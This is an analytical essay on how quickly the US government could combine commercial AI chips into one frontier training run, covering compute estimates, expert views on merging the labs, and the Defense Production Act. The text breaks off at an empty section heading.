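# How Quickly a Government Could Combine Commercial Computing Power into One Frontier Training Run

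## What one national training run would require

The most capable AI models of 2026 are neural networks that a few private companies train on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A frontier training run is meant to produce a model at least as capable as the best existing one. In November 2026 that was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A government directing such a run would need the use of enough chips, but a few companies own most of them and already use them for other work.

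The lead time is the time from the government's decision to the start of the run. It depends on law, networks, software and people, but first on how much computing the run needs and how much of that must happen in one place. The United States is the main case because most of the hardware is there. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

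### How developers train a frontier model

Training has two main stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and have it predict each fragment from the ones before it. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a large model may have a trillion or more. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the weights, measure the error in the predictions, calculate how a small change in each weight would have reduced that error, and adjust all the weights accordingly. A run repeats this step many thousands of times. The remaining error is called the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses information in text.

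No single chip can hold a frontier model or process the training text in a useful time, so engineers divide the work in two ways at once. They split the model across neighbouring chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times within a single step. They also run many copies of the whole model, each on its own slice of the text. At the end of a step, the copies combine their proposed changes, a process called synchronization, so that they all start the next step with the same weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, the proposed changes from one copy come to about two terabytes, and the next step cannot begin until the exchange is over. One slow copy holds up all the others, and a failed chip can halt the run until engineers restart it from a saved state. For this reason, developers pretrain on a campus, a data-centre site whose chips share a fast local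 network. Pretraining across distant sites is a harder engineering problem.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models acquire at this stage. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. A machine that produces attempts needs only a fairly recent copy of the weights, and it sends back text and a score, which use very little bandwidth. These machines can therefore be in different buildings or states, as long as they receive new weights from time to time. The chips that adjust the weights still need a fast network.

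The work of generating synthetic data is even easier to spread across clusters. Synthetic data is text that existing models produce to train a new one, such as worked solutions to math problems. The machines generating it don't need to communicate with each other, and they can start weeks before the main run. Developers can also use any free cluster for the small trial runs that help them choose training settings.

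A government whose chips are scattered needs to know how much the work that can be done on scattered chips contributes to a model's capability. The best public evidence is a set of figures that Kaplan released, summarized in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result, but o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. Anthropic obtained these scores under differing test settings, so a three-point gap may mean little, but a twelve-point gap is harder to attribute to those differences. The scores don't show how many operations each stage used, which a planner would most like to know.

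### Three forms of national run, and the clock

Because some stages of training need much more communication between machines than others, a government can organize a run in more than one way. In a priority run, the government has one lab train the model on a campus the lab already uses, while the country's other chips are used as before. In a divided run, one campus pretrains the model while other owners' machines generate data, run experiments and do reinforcement learning for it. In a linked run, several campuses pretrain the same model together and exchange updates over long-distance fibre.

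A priority run might need only a lab's consent, or an order under the Defense Production Act, the US law that lets the government require firms to fill its orders before those of other customers. A divided run involves more owners and more kinds of chip, but a delay in one part need not stop the rest. A linked run needs all of its campuses to work in sync for weeks.

For all of them, the lead time runs from the day the government signs the decision to the start of the main run. Earlier studies, draft orders and quiet talks with companies do not count, although good preparation would shorten the lead time. The main run starts with the first pretraining step of the model that the government intends to keep, on the hardware intended for it. Test runs in which engineers are still looking for faults count toward the lead time. For a divided run, the other owners' machines must also have begun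 to deliver work, and for a linked run, the campuses must also have begun to exchange updates on the real model.

The weeks or months of computing that follow are training time. Gathering more chips takes longer but shortens the training. An estimate that adds the two times together without saying so can make the gathering look faster or slower than it would be.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

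Analysts count AI chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Users* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates this number by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. One seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip designed by Google, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The calculation uses chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that real performance can differ.

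By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because a chip takes time to reach a working data centre after it is sold. About 16 million were in operation if that lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had around a quarter of the world's computing power and Meta roughly a tenth.

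According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies. The table gives the estimates for four developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The figure for xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 essay.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
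|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | none given | xAI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together come to about 3.6 million chips, consistent with Epoch AI's judgement that the three had fewer than 4 million. Adding Google and Meta brings the total to a little over 6 million. That is under 40% of the chips in operation if 16 million were running, and about half if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's supply. The Google and Meta figures are the least certain, because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other work.

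The rest of the chips do other work. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google's own lab. Meta uses a large share of its chips, which outside analysts put at 50–60% in mid-2025, to choose posts and advertisements. Smaller AI companies and firms that serve openly available models use many of the others. Even the labs use much of their capacity to answer customers' questions. OpenAI devoted roughly half of its computing to research and development in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at around 900,000 H100-equivalents.

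The company that owns the chips and the company with the skill to train a frontier model on them are often different. An order to OpenAI would not by itself bind Microsoft, which owns many of the machines OpenAI uses and also rents them to other customers. But the companies renting such machines do change in the ordinary course of business. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's campus of about 300,000 H100-equivalents in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates the rent for Colossus 1 and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 at up to $15 billion a year.

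These totals are from the end of 2025, a year ago, so they are a floor for what a government could find today. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and the amount that manufacturers add each quarter now doubles every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists shipments of 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026 by Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI.

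### How large the run has to be

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it performs (FLOP). Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's article, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new marks for capability. It adds that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the number covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The part of the run that needs constant communication between chips is therefore smaller than the total.

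The word "most" leaves room for larger runs. The commenter Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's biggest models, the Mythos and Fable line, probably took more. Nesov used 3×10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5 and about 1.5×10^27 for the company's next large pretraining run. A forum essay, *my picture of the present in ai*, estimates about 10^27 for the largest models of early 2026, including Mythos, by assuming that 200,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% of their peak rate. Such estimates are based on the chips a company could have used, and they can be too high. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov halved an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 models, from 50,000 H100s' worth of computing to about 25,000.

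Converting these sizes into chips and days requires an estimate of useful speed. An H100 can in principle perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but real training runs fall well short of this peak because chips wait for data and for one another. A cautious estimate is 4×10^14 useful operations a second for each H100-equivalent, which is about a fifth of the peak and half of what the forum essay assumes. At that speed, one H100-equivalent completes about 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

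That is around 2.4% of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. A campus of 300,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 1, would finish the same run in about 10 days. Several campuses are this large or larger. Amazon's site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI aimed in 2026 to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million. The table shows how many days runs of different sizes would take. Its last column is for the combined computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used at the end of 2025, rounded up.

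| Size of run (operations) | 300,000 chips | 1.4 million chips | 4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10 days | 2 days | under 1 day |
| 10^27 | 96 days | 21 days | 7 days |
| 10^28 | 965 days | 207 days | 72 days |

The arithmetic overstates the useful computing power of larger pools because it gives every added chip equal weight. In practice, synchronization takes a larger share of the time as the pool grows, and developers can split a training step among only so many copies of the model before extra copies stop helping.

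For a run of 10^26 operations, merging campuses could save at most about ten days over using a single campus of 300,000 chips. A merger that took ten days longer to arrange than a priority run would therefore finish later. At 10^27 operations, merging could save at most about three months over the same campus, or two weeks over a campus of 1.4 million chips. Merging starts to save enough time to justify a long setup only at around 10^28 operations. A campus the size of Colossus 1 would need more than two and a half years for a run of that size, and even the planned Colossus 2 would need seven months, so a government could spend four months linking sites and still finish sooner.

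Four million chips working for 100 days would perform about 1.4×10^28 operations. That is about 140 times the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of the year's Claude models and about nine times Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run. A government would have reason to pool the country's chips if it wanted to go well beyond the existing frontier, but one large campus has more than enough computing power to match it.

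That holds only if the government has the methods of a leading lab. Nesov guesses that techniques which became available during 2026 cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third, and Anthropic's low totals depend on such techniques. A state team using older methods would need more chips or more time to get the same result. If China had a tenth of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, it would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly seventy times what a 10^26 run needs over 100 days. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so a Chinese planner would reach the limits of a single campus much sooner than an American planner would.

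## Three answers: months, years, or no merger at all

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study relations with China, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. This was the first recommendation in its annual list. The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give the project's purchases priority over everyone else's. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter essay, lists what the commission left open, including who would lead the project, whether the top labs would merge and which lab's technical approach would win. The commission also gave no timetable.

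Other writers' answers differ widely. Some expect a government to have the country's chips working together within months of deciding to. Others think it would take a year or more. Still others would not merge the chips at all, because they think the government would get a strong model sooner from the labs as they are. Few estimate lead time directly, and the writers often have different projects in mind.

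### Months: the chips are already running

The case for months is that the slow work is already done. The chips sit in finished buildings with power and cooling, and a government would have only a few large owners to deal with. The labs are also used to training on machines that belong to someone else. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months after delivery to start earning money. By late 2025 it took only weeks, according to Epoch AI. Handing over a machine that already works should be faster still, at least physically.

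Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this view in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily, a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location, and the West will "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip). In his view, a joint venture between cloud providers, labs and the state would be enough, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the government would not need to seize the companies.

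Aschenbrenner's evidence for speed is the political response to Covid-19. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. This is good evidence that a frightened government can pass laws and spend money fast, but weaker evidence about computers, because rival engineering teams have to build something together, while a shutdown mostly requires people to stop what they are doing. Aschenbrenner also expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb, when more than two years passed between Einstein's letter of 1939 and the full-scale effort of December 1941. That kind of delay comes before the decision, so it isn't part of the lead time. The plan centres on a new trillion-dollar cluster, but Aschenbrenner says only that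 the project will build it in record time.

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, describes the most specific merger. A fictional company called OpenBrain leads the field with 20% of the world's AI computing power. All American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. In August 2027 the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%. In one of the two endings, the president carries out a version of the plan that November, closing the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By December OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival.

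According to the footnotes, this speed depends on cooperation from the competitors' leaders, who file no lawsuits and accept token payments. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governing structure. Even so, 20 of America's 70 percentage points stay outside the merger, because those chips are in small clusters, do critical work or are too hard to bring up to the security standard.

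The story also makes the engineering easier than it would be today. By late 2027 its AI systems do all the AI research. OpenBrain has also decided to improve its models through near-continuous reinforcement learning instead of giant new training runs, and the model it is working on at the time of the merger reuses an older model's pretraining. Distant machines can share reinforcement learning and experiments, so OpenBrain could use scattered data centres almost as soon as it got them. The scenario therefore can't be used to estimate how long a linked run would take to set up, because it describes something like a divided run.

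The Chinese government might have an easier time with the owners. In the story, China's one advantage is centralization, because almost all of its computing power works for a single company and more than half is at a single site. Hyperdimensional quotes Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and fill it with the million chips that Nvidia was about to ship there, though he added that China had not yet tried. Those chips had not been delivered, so no existing user would have had to give them up.

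### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

Berg and Ho (2025) concluded in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, that a merged American project could carry out a training run of 2×10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run when they wrote, which they took to be xAI's Grok 3 at around 4×10^26. They assumed that the government starts the project, that it pools private computing power and that spending reaches the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak.

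One of Berg and Ho's calculations assumes three years of spending at the rate of Apollo's peak, about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year at the 2025 size of the economy. They assumed that 80% would go to hardware and that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year. The three years of spending would then buy as much computing power as about $780 billion of hardware in 2025. An H100 performs about 2.2×10^10 operations a second per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, the total is 1.2×10^29 8-bit operations.

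The other calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion after depreciation and projected that American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. That comes to around 27 million H100-equivalents, which they estimated could perform about 3×10^29 operations in 100 days. That would require the chips to run at about 65% of their peak 8-bit speed. At 40% they would perform about 1.9×10^29 operations, close to the headline figure, and at 20%, a more cautious assumption, a little under 10^29. The two methods agree because ordinary sales growth was already on course to bring spending to the scale of the Apollo program.

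Berg and Ho then checked whether one site could get enough electricity. They estimated that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Power companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, so the project looked feasible. But they assumed that the hardware would draw only 40% of its full power because it would do only 40% of its peak arithmetic. Chips still use a good deal of electricity while waiting for data, and the site needs enough supply for the moments when all its chips are busy. At full power, it would need 18.5 gigawatts.

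A second estimate gives nearly the same number. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the chips Epoch AI tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the server and the building. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts those chips at 15 million H100 equivalents. Scaling up to 27 million gives about 18 gigawatts, although newer chips would need somewhat less.

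The correction makes a single large site harder to power. Berg and Ho suggested expanding the large sites at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, by drawing on nearby power plants. On their figures for each state's generating capacity, an 18.5-gigawatt site would need about 10% of Texas's capacity on top of the power already planned for Abilene, or 29% of Pennsylvania's on top of that planned for Homer City. They had put these shares at about 2% and 6%. A government in a hurry would find it easier to leave the chips where they already have power and use a divided or linked run.

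In a footnote to their estimate, Berg and Ho judged that consolidation alone, with no extra money or power, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. The year comes from growth in the computing power used for the largest runs. At fourfold a year, a lab needs 12 months to reach four times its present computing power and about 14 months to reach five times. The year is therefore the lead a merged project would have once it existed. Berg and Ho did not estimate how long merging would take, and a merger that took a year would cancel the whole gain. They also wrote that they had set aside the difficulties of obtaining the chips.

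The United States has probably passed the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho forecast, a year ahead of schedule. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI chips, about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, to grow two- to threefold in 2026. At America's 72% share, the country would now have 29 to 43 million, though some of these chips are still waiting for installation. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of America's largest technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2% of GDP, against Apollo's 0.8%. Companies have already provided the money that Berg and Ho expected a national project to bring, so a government's main remaining contribution would be to merge their computing power.

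### A year or more: work that money cannot hurry

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI doubt that such a project could use existing data centres. They studied the question for a year and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, lab researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says the project "needs a new data center build" with security designed in from the start. They consider it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated all the leading American labs. Data centres also depend on Chinese-made components, many of which China could use for spying or sabotage. Moving that supply chain to the United States would take years, and many of the necessary security measures would take "months to years to implement".

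Existing campuses routinely train frontier models, but Harris and Harris argue that the government could not keep a model trained there secret and that a rival could cripple the project whenever it chose. Their time estimate therefore depends on how much security a government demands. They write that compromised components are no reason to hold back, because there are ways to limit the damage, with tradeoffs. A government under pressure could start training on an existing campus while building a secure one, though Harris and Harris would see that as helping China. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, which outsiders cannot check.

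If the government did insist on a new campus, construction alone could take most of a year or longer. Berg and Ho report that xAI built the first stage of Colossus in a little over four months, whereas 16 months is normally very impressive for a similar project, and that power plants of more than three gigawatts have taken about five years. Matching xAI's speed would be harder for a government, which would also have to add protections that few commercial sites have. The staff would need vetting too, and Harris and Harris report that many researchers at the leading labs are Chinese nationals. *AI 2027* allows two months for expedited security clearances, and OpenBrain, its fictional lab, loses some of its staff in the process.

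Testing also causes delay, as Berg and Ho acknowledge in an objection to their own estimate. Before attempting a run hundreds of times larger than their last one, developers train a series of smaller models to learn how the best settings change with size, then carry out trial runs to expose faults that appear only when many more chips work together. Each trial's result decides what the next should be, so extra money can pay for more trials side by side but cannot shorten the sequence. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. This delay matters most for a run of 10^28 operations or more. A lab repeating a run of 10^26 on a campus it already uses has done most of the testing.

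Berg and Ho also considered when a government would be likely to act. If the cause were a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, Nvidia might be unable to supply the new hardware their estimate relies on. That would matter less for a merger of chips already in the country, and a war would also make a government more eager to attempt one. But few of those chips are idle, so a project would have to take most of them from someone who was using them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that tight supply had raised the hourly price of an AI chip by about 30% during the year.

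OpenAI has told Congress something similar about new capacity. In a May 2026 letter, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that models improve within months "but fielding new compute takes much longer". Lehane (2026) asked for a dedicated government supply of chips, data centres, power and operators, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency stock of oil. His example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because the machine was already there. The letter is mainly about running finished models, which takes fewer chips in one place than training does. OpenAI would also rather sell models to a government with its own machines than give up the ones it rents. Still, the example shows how much of the lead time a state can remove by preparing in advance.

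### No merger: the labs are faster as they are

One large campus is enough to train a model as good as the best existing one, so a government that wants no more than that could settle for a priority run. The lab would keep its staff, software and machines in place, and the government would mainly need an agreement with one company and its landlord. The commission's 2024 proposal relied on contracts and priority orders, so it was closer to this than its reference to the Manhattan Project suggests. Hyperdimensional notes that the priority rating would put the government first in line for chips and services but would not allow it to seize private property.

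The fullest discussion of whether to merge is an online essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the Western AGI projects or closing all but the leader. They accept that pooling computing power would speed up the work, but they weigh this against the bureaucracy of a single large project, the loss of new ideas when there are fewer competitors, and the chance that China would respond by trying to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. They are unsure which side outweighs the other. They tentatively prefer several projects, mainly because they fear concentrated power, and that objection would stand even if merging were quick.

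Davidson and Hadshar also dispute the common argument that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second project could still be profitable. American law also discourages monopolies. A government that wants control for national security can get it through defence contracts or partnerships with companies. American politics moved in that direction in June 2026, when Donald Trump spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The discussion was about a share of ownership or profits, which would leave every lab and every chip where it was.

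A reader of the essay went further and argued that full consolidation would probably slow progress, because an AI lab's pace depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, research priorities and debugging training runs. An organization that makes these decisions badly could fall behind a well-run one with a tenth of its budget, and the best of several competing labs is likely to be better managed than a single national one. The reader also thought the Manhattan Project was a poor precedent, because investors already fund AI on a huge scale and nobody yet knows exactly how the first AGI will work. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) also objects to nuclear analogies in AI policy. One of the two essayists tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow progress, but might reconsider if the merged project had far more computing power.

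The table gives three rough estimates of how much a merger would multiply the leading lab's computing power, and how long the lab would need to reach the same level alone if its computing power grew fourfold a year. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working chips at the end of 2025, and the judgement in *AI 2027* that the United States could easily bring together about 50%.

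| Estimate | Gain from merging | Time to reach it without merging |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, consolidation alone | 4–5 times | 12–14 months |
| *AI 2027*, share rising from 20% to 50% | 2.5 times | 8 months |
| OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, rising to 50% | 3.3–5 times | 10–14 months |

All three gains fall well short of tenfold, so a merged project would have to be run much better than the one the reader imagined. The right-hand column also has a real example. OpenAI went from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. In that year, it got about as much computing power through ordinary contracts as a merger would have given it.

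The gain is also likely to shrink, because the larger the leader's share of the world's computing power becomes, the less a government can add to it by taking chips from others. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that each of the two or three largest developers will have 15–20% of the world's computing power by December 2027. In an Epoch AI illustration, the top two together start with 20%, grow a third faster than the rest of the world, and reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

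Adam Thierer opposes any form of state ownership, including the equity stakes under discussion in 2026. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he describes competition as a process of discovery in which rival firms try different ideas and nobody knows in advance which will work. Once the government is an owner, officials have to choose which firms and technical solutions to support. His argument concerns innovation over years, so it has more force against a permanent merger than against a single run of a few months, which might do little harm. Kaplan attributes much of the ability of Anthropic's recent models to better algorithms, and a country with one lab would have fewer places to find the next ones.

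Much of the case against merging is about combining the labs themselves, including their managers, code and research plans. Moving machines to one leading lab is a smaller step because that lab can keep its own methods. The president in *AI 2027* mostly moves machines, although some of the competitors' staff come too. Dividing the run among the owners would require even less change, since the other owners could keep running their own machines and send in only data and results.

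### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what a government should want, such as how much secrecy to demand or how much power to gather in one place. The rest is about facts, including whether the owners would cooperate. The transfer in *AI 2027* takes about a month because nobody sues or holds out for a high price. An owner that did either could add months, unless the government can bind the company during the case. A priority run is less exposed to these delays because it involves fewer owners, one of whom might welcome the contract.

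How much a merger helps also depends on whether distant campuses can pretrain one model together. Aschenbrenner's hope of using every chip and Berg and Ho's estimate of 27 million chips both treat the country's chips as a single stock, but no single site is likely to have the power to run them all. If several campuses can pretrain together, a merger could make the main run much larger. Otherwise, the largest campus limits pretraining, though the additional chips can still produce data and do reinforcement learning.

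Nobody outside the labs knows how much testing a team needs before a much larger run will work, or how much of it the team must repeat when it moves to unfamiliar chips. A few weeks of testing would leave most of a merger's advantage intact, while a year would cancel it. How much government management would slow a lab is just as uncertain. The reader who expected a merger to slow progress called that expectation a gut feeling, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Thierer offers a measurement. The closest evidence is the record of governments that have taken over working industries or tried to pool computers.

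## How soon a government order would bind the owners

An owner that does not want to hand over its chips can delay a merger until an order binds it. In the United States, the order would most likely rest on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I gives the president two powers, and Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that one is far better established than the other.

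The priority power puts the government's order, called a rated order, first in line for something a firm already sells. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software and IT services. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers it settled law.

The allocation power goes much further, letting the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever terms seem necessary for national defense. A companion clause lets the president make any capable firm accept a contract. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected vaccines and test kits during the Covid-19 pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein cites, found that agencies have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

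An administration would at least have a procedure for allocating materials, services and facilities, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The department first writes a plan that lists the resources to be allocated and where they would come from, and weighs the effect on the civilian market. It can then order a company to set capacity aside for future priority-rated orders.

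### Deadlines and grounds for refusal

The Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the official collection of US agency rules, sets short deadlines for answering rated orders. A rated order is either DO, which takes precedence over ordinary orders, or DX, which takes precedence over both DO and ordinary orders. A firm has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the government can require an answer within 12 hours if a hazard is imminent and within 6 if it has already occurred. A war or a large cyberattack might qualify as such a hazard, but it would be harder to argue that a rival country's lead in AI does.

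A firm must accept a rated order unless an exception applies. It may refuse if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also refuse if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. It must refuse a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. It may not refuse because the order conflicts with ordinary customers' orders. The Commerce Department can override any of these exceptions.

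If the government already rents capacity from a cloud company, it can add a rating to the existing contract, and the company must give that contract preference from the day it receives the change. However, a change that significantly alters the company's schedule counts as a new order, so the timing would start over if a small contract grew to 300,000 chips.

Ratings also pass down the supply chain. Once OpenAI accepted a rated order, it would have to place rated orders with the suppliers it needed, including Microsoft, which would have to answer. If both companies used all the time allowed, the two steps would take four weeks at the DX rating and six at DO. The Energy Department handles priorities for energy, and the Commerce rules exclude certain communications services, so a linked run that needed more electricity and long-distance fibre might need orders from several departments.

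Wilful disobedience is a crime, but the Act's maximum fine is $10,000, about 21 seconds of the rent that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1 and part of its neighbour. Executives would probably worry more about prison and court injunctions. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chip manufacturer's guide to the rules, covers the penalties and injunctions.

### What a government could demand

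A government assembling a training run would want chip time, and would want the customers using the chips removed. It might also want a lab's labour, and perhaps the weights of its existing models. There is little doubt that the Defense Production Act covers AI. President Biden used a milder part of it, the power to collect information, to make AI companies report on their training runs. The meaning of "national defense" is not a serious obstacle either. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have relied on an ever-expanding definition.

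The government's claim to chip time is the strongest, because cloud companies sell it every day. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave could not refuse a rated order by saying they were full. Meta would be harder to compel, because it uses most of its chips itself and could invoke the exception for items made for a firm's own use. But a firm that has sold some of those items in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of its output that it sold, whichever is greater. By renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, xAI has therefore probably exposed about 300,000 H100-equivalents to rated orders that it might otherwise have refused.

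A company must delay ordinary orders if it cannot otherwise meet a rated one, even if that means diverting goods that are ready for delivery. This rule would let the government displace a lab or an advertising system from a computing cluster it had reserved for years. The principle is well founded, but nobody has used it to clear a data center campus, and the company would be entitled to use its idle machines first. A judge might also see an order that displaced most of a cloud company's customers as effectively an allocation. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two findings the president must make before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce and essential to national defense, and it must be impossible to meet defense needs without seriously disrupting normal civilian supply.

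The government's power to make a lab train a new model is much more doubtful. Rozenshtein considers a related demand, that Anthropic retrain its Claude models without their safety restrictions, and concludes that the result would look like a new product. Some agencies hold that firms can be made to supply things they do not normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly and did not. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical when officials claim sweeping powers under ambiguous statutes, and it recently struck down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs on that basis. The government's best argument is that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology.

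Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have a stronger case under the Act, which expressly grants a power to compel. A lab might also argue that the First Amendment protects its training choices as speech, a question courts have not settled. Even a valid order would bind only the company, because the priority power excludes employment contracts. The lab's researchers could still refuse or resign.

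Whether a government could order a lab to hand over model weights is also untested. Labs usually sell access to a model and keep the weights, so a lab could argue that it does not supply them. That argument would be weaker if the lab had already installed a model on government machines, as OpenAI did with o3 at Los Alamos. Even then, the lab would have agreed only to let the government run the model, not to give another company the weights to build on.

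### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

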